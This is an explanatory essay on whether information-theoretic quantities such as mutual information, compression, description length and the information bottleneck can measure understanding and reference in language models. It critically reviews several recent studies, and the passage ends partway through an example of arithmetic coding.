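# Information-theoretic measures of understanding and reference in AI systems, and whether they can be falsified

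## Which quantities are measured, and what do understanding and reference mean here?

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty, including how much one learns from an event and how much one thing reveals about another, both counted in bits. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 as a theory of communication, for problems such as sending a message down a noisy telephone line. Several researchers now apply it to the old philosophical questions of understanding and reference, asking whether AI systems understand what they process and whether their words refer to anything. They mostly study large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT.

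An AI system's good answers don't settle whether it understands what it says or refers to anything. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, replied that a certified answer is not yet a solution, because mathematicians still lack a proof that they can understand and use. Their complaint concerns human understanding. Whether the system that found the proof understands fluids is a separate question, and people who agree on every fact about its performance can still disagree about it. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests what AI models have learned, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand.

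One response to the dispute over the word "understanding" is to define it as something that can be calculated. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (Wang, Ding and Zou, 2025) defines a model's understanding as the number of bits that its internal state keeps about a sentence. The internal state is the set of numbers the network computes at some layer while it processes an input. Whether this is the right calculation depends on what the bits measure.

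### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

If an outcome x has probability p(x), its surprisal is

−log₂ p(x)

bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, and a one-in-64 event carries 6. Entropy is the average surprisal of a variable X, which is how uncertain one is before observing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates entropy with a race between eight horses. If all eight had the same chance of winning, the entropy would be 3 bits. In Bédard's race, the favourite wins half the time and the four weakest horses each win one time in 64, and the entropy drops to 2 bits. This means that no unambiguous code can report the winners of many such races in fewer than 2 bits per race on average.

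Shannon information depends only on the probabilities of the messages. A source that chooses between two messages produces at most 1 bit per choice, whether the messages are two letters or two encyclopaedias. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes information in Shannon's theory as "unrelated to the meaning, structure or content of individual messages". A measure of understanding based on Shannon information therefore starts from a theory that deliberately leaves out meaning.

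Mutual information brings in a second variable. It is the number of bits, on average, that observing Y removes from the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y.

Take a town where it rains on half of all days, and a system with an internal state that has two values, "rain" and "dry". The state matches the weather 90% of the time, whichever way the weather turns out. Before anyone looks at the state, the weather has an entropy of 1 bit. After a look, the weather agrees with the state with probability 0.9, for a surprisal of 0.152 bits, and disagrees with probability 0.1, for a surprisal of 3.322 bits. The average is

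0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A match rate of 90% sounds like nine tenths of the way to perfect knowledge, but in bits it is only a little over half.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the weather also carries 0.531 bits about the state. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, calls it "something like a super-charged correlation coefficient", because it picks up every kind of statistical dependence, not just linear ones. It does not measure accuracy. A state that matched the weather only 10% of the time would carry the same 0.531 bits, since anyone who knew how often it matched could predict the weather by reversing it.

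The example gave the town's probabilities, but a real network's probabilities have to be estimated, which is hard. Chodrow points out that calculating mutual information requires a good estimate of the joint distribution of both variables, and that a tiny value is hard to tell from zero. Wang and colleagues say they compute a lower bound on mutual information instead of its exact value because an internal state in a language model may consist of thousands of numbers.

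Conditional mutual information measures what Y adds about X for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

If the system's state Y only copies a printed forecast Z, it adds 0 bits about the weather for anyone who has read the forecast. Knowing Z can also make Y more informative. Suppose Z is a coin toss that decides each morning whether the state shows the true weather or its opposite. The state alone then carries 0 bits about the weather, but the state and the coin toss together determine the weather, which is one full bit.

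### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose a second internal state copies the rain state, again with 90% accuracy, and has no other contact with the weather. The copy agrees with the weather when both steps are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the weather, so the copy carries 0.320 bits about it, compared with 0.531 for the original.

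A better copying rule could have lost less. None could have gained anything, and this is what the data processing inequality states. If X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. Someone who learns Y first gains I(X;Y) bits about X, and learning Z afterwards adds nothing, since Z depends on X only through Y. Someone who learns Z first gains I(X;Z) bits, and Y then adds I(X;Y|Z). Both people end up knowing the same two things, so their totals must agree:

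I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

If a language model learns about today's weather only from a typed report, its internal states hold at most as many bits about the weather as the report does, however large the network. This limit applies to the amount of information, not to how easy it is to use. A network that turns a photograph into the word "rain" adds no information about the weather, but it puts information from the photograph into a form that anyone can read. If the model also has a second source, such as a camera on the roof, the limit set by the report no longer holds.

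### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Mutual information takes no account of how complicated the relation between two variables is. Description length does. It is the number of bits needed to state a model M plus the data D as encoded with that model:

L(M) + L(D|M), where L(D|M) = −log₂ P(D|M)

Writing out the weather in the rainy town directly for 1,000 days takes 1,000 bits. Someone who already has the system's state for each of those days can do it in about 469 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule that the state is right nine times in ten. That rule takes few bits to state. If it took 600, the total would be 1,069 bits, which is longer than writing the weather out directly. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example of a record of the heavens, the laws of gravity go into the model and the measurement errors make up the rest of the description.

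Kolmogorov complexity does away with probabilities altogether. It is the length of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal computer U print a given string x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of ten thousand 1s and the first ten thousand digits of π both have low Kolmogorov complexity, because short programs can print them. A record of coin tosses almost always has a complexity about equal to its length, because no much shorter program can reproduce it. High complexity is therefore not evidence of meaning. Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant.

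No program can compute K in general. If one could, a short program could use it to check numbers one by one and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that short program would itself be a description of the number, and far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can instead run an ordinary compressor such as gzip and treat the compressed length as an upper limit. Every practical measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, including those behind the theory that understanding is a kind of compression, uses a substitute of this sort.

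### What people ask of understanding

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reviews what philosophers and cognitive scientists require for understanding. Most accounts start from the idea that understanding a thing means seeing how its parts fit together. The philosopher James Woodward makes this "seeing" testable by saying that someone who understands a system can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Many authors also require success on cases unlike any met before, and some require explanation. *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), a mathematician's article in Nautilus, describes mathematics as understanding why a proof works and carrying the idea into new contexts.

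Chen and colleagues test these requirements on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real observations. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, half of g times the time squared, and ignores air friction. If most of the times in an assessment are in the table, LOOK-UP might get 83% right and EQUATION 76%. A scientist who identifies understanding with benchmark scores will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who looks inside the programs will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. EQUATION also has the advantage when a time is missing from the table.

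When friction is negligible and every time is in the table, both programs return the correct distance, so their outputs have the same mutual information with the true distance. A measure computed only over the table's entries therefore cannot distinguish understanding from storage. To do that, a measure has to cover new inputs or altered circumstances, or depend on how the program gets its answers.

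The scientists' disagreement reflects a split in the literature. Model-based accounts, as Chen and colleagues call them, define understanding as having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Some authors also require that the model or ability came from contact with its subject, or that the system has conscious experience. Since there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, none of the quantities above bears on that last requirement. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires an internal model that follows real regularities, stable principles that link the model to its target, and reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current networks often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they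 learn does little to unify different phenomena.

Understanding, as used here, is a matter of degree. A system understands a subject to the extent that it captures how the subject's parts depend on one another, well enough to handle new cases and correctly judge what would have happened under different conditions. Explaining the subject is a stricter requirement, and a system can meet the others without being able to do it.

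### Reference

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. Resembling a thing is not enough to refer to it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. As the Harvard Gazette retells it, most people would deny that the ant, which has never had any connection to Churchill, has made a picture of him.

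Causal-historical accounts explain reference by that kind of contact. A speaker's "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to the man. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On this view, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures were photographs of strawberries and the people who sorted them meant strawberries.

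Understanding and reference can therefore each occur without the other. A child who has heard Napoleon's name once can ask who Napoleon was, and the question is about him even though the child understands nothing of his career. The classifier may likewise refer to strawberries without understanding them. An equation can illustrate understanding without reference, since the same one describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a simple circuit. A program that had mastered the equation would understand how the quantities depend on one another, but nothing in the equation would make the program's understanding about springs rather than circuits.

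Chen and colleagues describe a harder case for measurement, an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Conversations with another person, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met Alex B. If its state is about Alex alone, no number computed only from that state can show this, because the number would be the same if the therapist had talked to Alex B. instead. A measure of reference has to use data about the system's past or surroundings.

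For language models, the dispute is over grounding, which is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to their referents. Those who think models can refer say that a model inherits a connection to Napoleon and to strawberries through the people who wrote its training text. Critics say a model would need senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world "in a way that ChatGPT is not". On her view, understanding requires grounding too.

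### Definitions, linking hypotheses and three targets

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Wang and colleagues can define "understanding" as the mutual information between a sentence and an internal state, and no experiment could refute that, because a definition is not a falsifiable claim. An experiment can refute a linking hypothesis, the claim that a measured quantity tracks understanding or reference in the sense people already cared about. One such hypothesis is that models that keep more bits of a sentence correctly answer more counterfactual questions about it. A model that kept nearly every bit but failed the questions would count against this hypothesis. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction when they ask whether a benchmark score constitutes understanding or is only evidence for it. The data processing inequality is a theorem, so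 no experiment can refute it either, but the claim that a particular model receives information about the weather only through text is empirical and could be false.

The measures also have different targets. Wang and colleagues measure how much of the input a system keeps. Surprisal and description length measure how well a system predicts data. In the rainy town, the mutual information between state and weather measured how closely a state tracks the world. Each target needs its own linking hypothesis, because one system can score very differently on the three.

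A newspaper in that town prints "rain" or "dry" each morning and is right nine days in ten. A program stores the printed word without error but treats the newspaper as 99% reliable. It keeps the whole input, 1 bit out of 1, and its state tracks the weather with 0.531 bits, the most the newspaper allows. Its predictions can be scored by the average surprisal of the actual weather under the probabilities it assigns. Chodrow shows that, up to rescaling, this is the only score that rewards honest probabilities and depends only on the probability given to what happened. The program averages 0.677 bits, while always predicting fifty-fifty would average 1. If the program learned to treat the newspaper as the correct 90% reliable, its average would improve to 0.469, but the amount kept and the tracking would not change. A more accurate newspaper would improve the tracking, and the program would still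 keep one bit.

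## Is understanding the amount of information a system keeps?

The program that stored the town's newspaper forecast kept all the information in it, even though it misjudged how reliable the paper was. Wang and colleagues measure understanding by how much information a system keeps, using the mutual information I(S;E) between a sentence S and the model's internal state E just before the final layer. They argue that benchmark scores depend heavily on the choice of dataset and questions, so a good score may not reflect a grasp of language. They also reason that deeper understanding needs the fine detail of a sentence, and that a model can't use detail it has lost.

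### From recovered words to bits

Wang and colleagues get their lower bound on I(S;E) by training a decoder to recover the sentence from the state and proving two theorems that convert the decoder's success rate into bits.

The first theorem goes from sentences to tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. For a sentence of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

I(S;E) ≥ Σ I(tᵢ;E) + Δ, where Δ = H(t₁, …, tₙ) − Σ H(tᵢ)

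The correction Δ, which is negative or zero, is needed because tokens predict one another. After "once upon a", the word "time" adds little information, so adding up the information in the four words separately would count much of it more than once. The proof starts from I(S;E) = H(S) − H(S|E). The uncertainty left about the whole sentence, H(S|E), cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties left about each token alone, because knowing the earlier tokens cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about later ones. Replacing H(S|E) with that sum gives the theorem.

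The second theorem rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result about how much uncertainty remains after a guess that is usually right. Suppose the decoder recovers a fraction P of the tokens, from a vocabulary of V possible tokens. Someone who sees its guess still has to find out whether the guess is right, which takes H_b(P) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. When the guess is wrong, at most log₂(V − 1) further bits pick out the correct token. So

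H(t|E) ≤ H_b(P) + (1 − P) log₂(V − 1)

Wang and colleagues then assume that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, which gives each token log₂ V bits of entropy to begin with. For a large vocabulary, the average information per token comes out as

I(t;E) ≥ P log₂(V − 1) − H_b(P)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 90% recovery, this is 13.6 bits out of a possible 15.6. The figure is too high for real English, because the assumption makes all tokens equally common, including "the" and "zebra".

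### What the recovery tests found

Wang and colleagues tested seven models. RoBERTa-large and DistilBERT are encoder-only models, which read a sentence in both directions and learn by filling in hidden words. OPT, Mistral, Falcon, GPT-Neo and Llama-2-7B are decoder-only models, which read from left to right and learn to predict the next token, as the models behind chatbots do. For each model, the researchers trained a linear decoder, which scores every token in the vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They trained the decoders on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia text, and then tested them on 200 texts from each of several other datasets, including news stories, customer reviews and ChatGPT's output.

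The encoders scored higher on most measures, although they are much smaller. On news stories, DistilBERT had a token F1 score of 0.888 and RoBERTa 0.877, followed by OPT with 0.818, Mistral with 0.782, Llama-2 with 0.769 and Falcon with 0.706. (Token F1 combines the share of the decoder's tokens that belong in the text with the share of the text's tokens that the decoder recovers.) But DistilBERT came last of the seven on news in BLEU-4, which measures matching runs of up to four words. Every model did worse on longer texts, and none had an F1 above 0.64 on reviews of 800 to 1,500 tokens.

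Recovery also changed differently across the layers of the two kinds of model. In OPT, it rose over the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the output, which Wang and colleagues call "forgetting". In RoBERTa, it declined gradually from the first layer to the last.

I think the encoders' lead has a duller explanation than better understanding.

A model trained to fill in blanks has to identify the token that belongs at each position from its final state there, which is nearly the same task as the recovery test. A left-to-right model has to identify the next token instead. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compares models with the same architecture and training data but different objectives. Information about the current token shrank from layer to layer in the left-to-right model, while in the fill-in-the-blank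 model it shrank and then rose again in the top two layers. RoBERTa shows no such rise in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but both experiments fit the idea that the training task determines how easily the current token can be read from the model's states.

To test whether making more tokens recoverable improves understanding, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-2.7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for token recovery on Wikipedia articles, leaving only the final layer unchanged. On a sentence-similarity test, OPT's correlation with the correct ratings barely rose, from 0.8778 to 0.8784, while Mistral's rose from 0.8910 to 0.9090. Clustering scientific papers by topic improved more. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true topics, Llama-2 rose from 0.106 to 0.156 and Mistral from 0.034 to 0.144, though OPT rose only from 0.157 to 0.159. OPT's accuracy at classifying news rose from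 0.706 to 0.760.

These gains are hard to interpret because any further training might have helped. Wang and colleagues compare each tuned model only with its original, and they report no control model trained for equally long on the same articles with a different objective, such as ordinary next-token prediction. Differences between the models offer little support either, because although OPT recovered tokens from news better than Mistral, Mistral was better at judging sentence similarity before any tuning.

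### When the sentence-level guarantee reaches zero

Wang and colleagues report recovery scores, not bits per sentence. The following calculation is not theirs, but it needs only their two theorems and an estimate of the entropy of English. When the theorems are combined, the entropies of the separate tokens cancel out, and so does the assumption that all tokens are equally likely. If h is the entropy of the text per token, with each token predicted from those before it, then

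I(S;E)/n ≥ h − H_b(P) − (1 − P) log₂(V − 1)

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to predict 925 stories from Reddit and estimated an entropy of about 3.69 bits per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, perfect recovery therefore guarantees 3.69 bits per token, not 15.6. At 90% recovery, the guarantee is 3.69 − 0.47 − 1.56 = 1.66 bits. The guarantee reaches zero at about 81% recovery. At 70%, the calculation gives −1.87 bits, which guarantees nothing because mutual information is never negative.

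The threshold depends on h. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that text keeps getting easier to predict over contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. If h is 3 bits per token in a long document, the guarantee ends at about 85% recovery. Short sentences give a reader less context, so h is higher. If it is 5 bits, the guarantee ends at about 73%. Using a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Mistral's, changes these percentages little.

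Token F1 only roughly approximates P, but Mistral, Llama-2, GPT-Neo and Falcon all scored below 0.81 on news. For these models, the theorems may not guarantee even one bit of information about the sentence. The models may still have kept the sentence, because Fano's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a wrong guess leaves all the other tokens equally likely, and real errors are seldom that uninformative.

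### Copies, gibberish and untrained networks

A tighter bound would not fix the definition. I(S;E) can never exceed H(S), the entropy of the sentence, and a plain copy of the sentence reaches that maximum. By this definition, a text file therefore understands a sentence as well as any system could. A linear decoder can also recover the sentence perfectly if the file stores each token as 50,000 digits, all zeros except for a single one marking the token. By the data processing inequality, further processing by a model cannot increase the information in the copy.

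Gibberish made of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits per token, about four times as many as English stories. By this definition, a system that stores both perfectly would understand the gibberish about four times as well.

Real language models are surprisingly close to copies. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different inputs almost surely lead to different internal states in a standard decoder-only model. The proof treats the state as a smooth function of the model's parameters. For any two inputs, some setting of the parameters gives different states, and for this kind of function that implies that the settings giving identical states form a vanishingly thin set. Random initialization almost surely misses that set, and finitely many steps of ordinary training do not lead into it.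 The paper also reports a comparison of about 5 billion pairs of inputs in real models, which found no two with the same state.

They then recovered the text from the states at every position in a layer. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens for the first position, runs the model on each, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2, including ten prompts of random tokens, and every token of 50 short prompts from a compressed version of Mistral-7B.

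If the exact state always identifies the input, then I(S;E) equals H(S), and every model that the theorem covers gets the maximum score, as does an untrained network with random parameters. The differences that Wang and colleagues measured between decoder-only models must then be differences in how easily a linear decoder can read the tokens. Their definition does not measure this, though it may matter a great deal for what a model can do.

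### Counting only what bears on the subject

In an earlier proposal, *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, Cope and McBurney (2021) avoid the copying problem by considering what the information is about and what the system does with it. They wanted to score an explanation by how much it improves the listener's understanding, so they first had to measure understanding. They use a version of mutual information based on Kolmogorov complexity, I(x;y) = K(y) − K(y|x), where K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x.

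With it they divide up an agent's internal state z relative to some phenomenon p, such as the tides. The relevant information is everything in the state that bears on p. The specific information bears on p and on nothing else. Knowledge of the Moon's gravity is relevant to the tides but also to the orbits of satellites, while the times of high water at one harbour might be specific to the tides. Their score for understanding multiplies several factors:

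κ = self-report × compression × integration × use × I(z;p) / K(p)

The last fraction is the share of the phenomenon's information that the agent has. Compression increases as the agent's encoding of the relevant information gets closer to the shortest possible one. Integration increases when more of the relevant information is also used for other subjects, so specific facts on their own add little to it. Self-report is 1 if the agent claims to understand p and 0 otherwise.

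Use is the agent's performance on a set of fair tests. Cope and McBurney decide which tests are fair using AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions from its observations. On a fair test, AIXI must get full marks when it has both p and the agent's background knowledge, and nothing when it has only one of them. A text file with a complete description of the tides has all the information, but it takes no actions, so it scores zero for use and zero overall.

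The formula also has odd consequences. Someone who understood the tides but modestly denied it would score zero, and so would a chatbot trained to deny understanding anything. A physicist who could work out the tides from general principles alone might have no information specific to them, and the integration formula would then require dividing by zero. Cope and McBurney acknowledge that neither K nor AIXI is computable, so no one can calculate the score, and they report no experiments.

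### The information bottleneck

Other researchers start from the opposite idea, that learning means throwing most of the input away. This idea's mathematical form is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in *The information bottleneck method* (1999). In their example, a transcript of recorded speech has entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave, but it keeps the words and their meaning. Someone who wants to know what the speaker said can discard the rest.

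Shannon's theory alone cannot tell them what to discard, so Tishby and colleagues add a second variable Y, which stands for whatever matters. The aim is to turn the input X into a compressed state Z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the state keeps about the input, and the second is the number of bits it keeps about what matters, multiplied by a weight β. When β is zero, the best state keeps no information about the input, and it keeps more detail as β grows.

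Suppose the newspaper in the rainy town prints a lottery number from one to eight next to its forecast. A state that copies both keeps 4 bits, of which 0.531 are about the weather. A state that copies only the forecast keeps 1 bit, with the same 0.531 about the weather. Each state's score is the number of bits it keeps minus β times the number about the weather, and lower is better. If β is 4, the full copy scores 4 − 2.12 = 1.88, the forecast alone scores 1 − 2.12 = −1.12, and a blank state scores 0. If β is 1, the blank state has the lowest score.

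All this depends on the choice of Y. The state that keeps only the forecast is useless to someone holding a lottery ticket. Tishby and colleagues make the same point about speech, where the relevant variable might be the words or the speaker's identity. The bottleneck can measure how efficiently a state serves a purpose only after somebody has chosen that purpose.

### Do language models learn by forgetting?

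For a model that learns to predict text, the obvious choice of Y is the text that comes next. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the bottleneck to language models with this choice of Y in *Learning is Forgetting*. They use "complexity" for the information Z carries about the preceding text, I(X;Z), and "expressivity" for the information it carries about the following text, I(Y;Z). Since most long passages occur only once, they approximate both texts by runs of one to four tokens.

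To estimate the information, Conklin and colleagues scale every internal state to the same length, so that only its direction counts, and compare it with 100 random directions. They divide each state among these directions according to how close it is to each one. They then use the entropy of the result, averaged over the layers, as an estimate of the entropy of the model's states. They say this estimate is useful for comparing models on the same data but need not match the true entropy.

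The researchers used 10,000 samples of web text to test snapshots from the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model. Early in training, the model's states gained information about the following text. Later, as its prediction error levelled off, the states became more compressed, losing information about the current token while keeping what they had about the next. The 32-billion-parameter version did much the same. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first phase but then failed to compress, and drifted slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

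Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true limit for large vocabularies, so they use the line on which complexity equals expressivity as a simplified optimum. They note that the true limit may be stricter. They define optimality as the ratio of expressivity to complexity, which is the number of bits a state contains about the following text for each bit it contains about the preceding text.

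They then compared these quantities with average scores on six benchmarks for 47 open models:

| Quantity | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is how much a model's states reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a reply. It predicted performance better than compression did, which suggests that the kind of information a model keeps matters more than how little it keeps. Models also did better when a larger share of their information was about the context rather than the current token. Optimality had a correlation of only 0.07 with how well models followed precise instructions.

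These are correlations among finished models, many from the same few families, so they don't show that compression causes good performance. Compression can also arise for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In simplified models, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports the same expansion followed by compression when some tokens are much more common than others and the internal state is small relative to the vocabulary. The compression phase disappeared when either condition was removed. Inside trained models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on meaning is weak around the most compressed middle layers, where the particular words used have the most influence.

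### Compression and human categories

If good compression were understanding, people should compress information well. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgments from classic psychology experiments in the 1970s. People in those experiments judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fit categories such as "bird" or "furniture". The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

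The researchers grouped each model's internal states for these items into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small encoder-only model, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. The models matched human judgments of typicality less well, such as the judgment that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The similarity between a model's states for an item and for its category correlated with human ratings at below 0.15 in most decoder-only models and at 0.38 in BERT.

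Shani and colleagues then scored the groupings with a formula inspired by the information bottleneck:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits an item's group C reveals about the item's identity, and the researchers set β to 1. A low L means few bits and tight groups. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

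The comparison is biased towards the models. Their clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that searches for groups with the smallest squared distances from their centres, and those distances are one of the two terms in L. The human categories were not chosen to minimise distances in a language model's internal space. The models' clusters would therefore probably have scored better on L even if models and people organised concepts in the same way. The weak typicality correlations don't depend on k-means in the same way, so they are better evidence of a difference.

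Shani and colleagues also found no relation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.20). Conklin and colleagues' ratio did predict benchmark performance, but it measures information about nearby text, whereas L measures how tightly a list of nouns clusters. "Compression" refers to a different quantity in each case, so evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other.

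### Can both views be right?

A model can keep its whole input and still appear to forget most of it, depending on how researchers measure forgetting. Suppose two sentences lead to states that differ only in the sixth decimal place. The exact states still distinguish the sentences, so no information is lost, but the states look identical when rounded to two decimal places. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that earlier reports of compression arose in this way. In networks without noise whose units never map two different inputs to the same output, the true mutual information with the input cannot change during training. Researchers in the earlier experiments had sorted the states into bins, and the compression they measured was the states clustering together.

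Conklin and colleagues' 100 reference points also measure the states only coarsely. Their "forgetting" is therefore compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof, because a model can keep every distinction while making some large and others tiny. The architecture also makes it harder for a model to actually lose information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tend to inhibit compression.

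Wang and colleagues report that making tokens easier to recover improves a model's performance, but in Conklin and colleagues' data the models with less token information performed better. These results could both be true, since the first comes from altering three models and the second from comparing 47. The tasks also differ, since sentence similarity and clustering use a model's internal states directly, while the benchmarks score its answers. To separate these explanations, an experiment could train copies of a single model on the same text for the same length of time, some for token recovery and some for next-token prediction, and then test all of them on both kinds of task.

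Even a clear result would miss something that understanding requires. For times in the table, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs that predict how far an object falls, can tie on both the amount of information kept and the bottleneck trade-off for every value of β. This is because both quantities depend only on how often inputs, states and targets occur together. The programs do differ in length, since a large table takes many more bits to write down than a short formula.

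## Is understanding a form of compression?

Some theorists hold that understanding is the kind of saving that EQUATION makes over LOOK-UP. As the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it in 2006, "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) trace this idea from Chaitin to the builders of today's language models, and argue that understanding produces compression but is not itself compression.

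### When a formula is shorter than a table

The description length L(M) + L(D|M) gives Chaitin's slogan an exact form. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen made it the basis of a statistical method, the minimum description length principle. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the principle broadly as the idea that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them. In Rissanen's original version, the sum is the length of a two-part code, whose second part corrects the model's predictions.

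Suppose a physics class times 1,000 falls of a ball and records each distance to the nearest centimetre, up to about ten metres. Everyone already has the list of times, so only the distances need to be written down. There are 1,024 possible distances, so each takes 10 bits. LOOK-UP stores all the distances and leaves nothing to correct. Say EQUATION takes 200 bits to state. Because of air friction and careless timing, each of its predictions is off by one of four equally likely amounts, which takes 2 bits to correct. A longer formula that allows for friction takes 300 bits and leaves 1 bit per fall to correct.

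| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| EQUATION | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| EQUATION with friction | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

For n falls, the total description length is 10n with the table, 200 + 2n with the simple formula and 300 + n with the formula that includes friction. The table is shortest for fewer than 25 falls, the simple formula for between 25 and 100, and the formula with friction for more than 100. How well a model compresses therefore depends on how much data it has to cover.

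A new fall that isn't in the table takes the full 10 bits to encode with LOOK-UP, but still only 2 with EQUATION. This makes compression a promising measure of understanding, because a regularity that shortens a long record often holds in new cases too.

### From Chaitin to Sutskever

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter tied compression to prediction in a 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The link runs through a predictor that Ray Solomonoff had described in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor S averages the forecasts of every possible program, and gives a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), so that short programs count for most. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, set out what follows for any data x:

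−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The right-hand side is a two-part code, with the program as the model. Since the average includes q with weight 2^−ℓ(q), it gives the data at least 2^−ℓ(q) times the probability that q does. Solomonoff's predictor therefore does at least as well as the best two-part code. However, nobody can compute it, because it would have to run every program.

Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2018) brought the idea into the philosophy of understanding. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise his view, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, that together generate useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description. The process matters because someone who has memorised Newton's formula but can't multiply can't use it to work anything out. The information must also be useful, and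 counting bits doesn't show which information is.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, applied the idea to language models in talks and interviews in 2023. He argued that text is a "projection of the world", so a network that predicts the next word well enough has to work out the rules of the world that produced the text. His example is a detective story, where a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot to predict the name that the detective reveals at the end.

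### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Sutskever's argument relies on the fact that arithmetic coding turns a good predictor into a good compressor. For example, a sender could encode three days of weather (rain, rain, dry) using a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 3/4 every day. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower three quarters to rain and the top quarter to dry. The first day is rainy, so the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.75. The sender then divides this interval in the same proportions, and the second rainy day narrows it to 0 to 0.5625. The third day is dry, so the sender keeps the top quarter of that, from about 0.422 to 0.5625.

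Any number in that last interval identifies the whole sequence. The sender transmits one that is short in binary, and here the four bits 0111 are enough. A receiver with the same forecaster repeats the divisions to recover the weather sequence.

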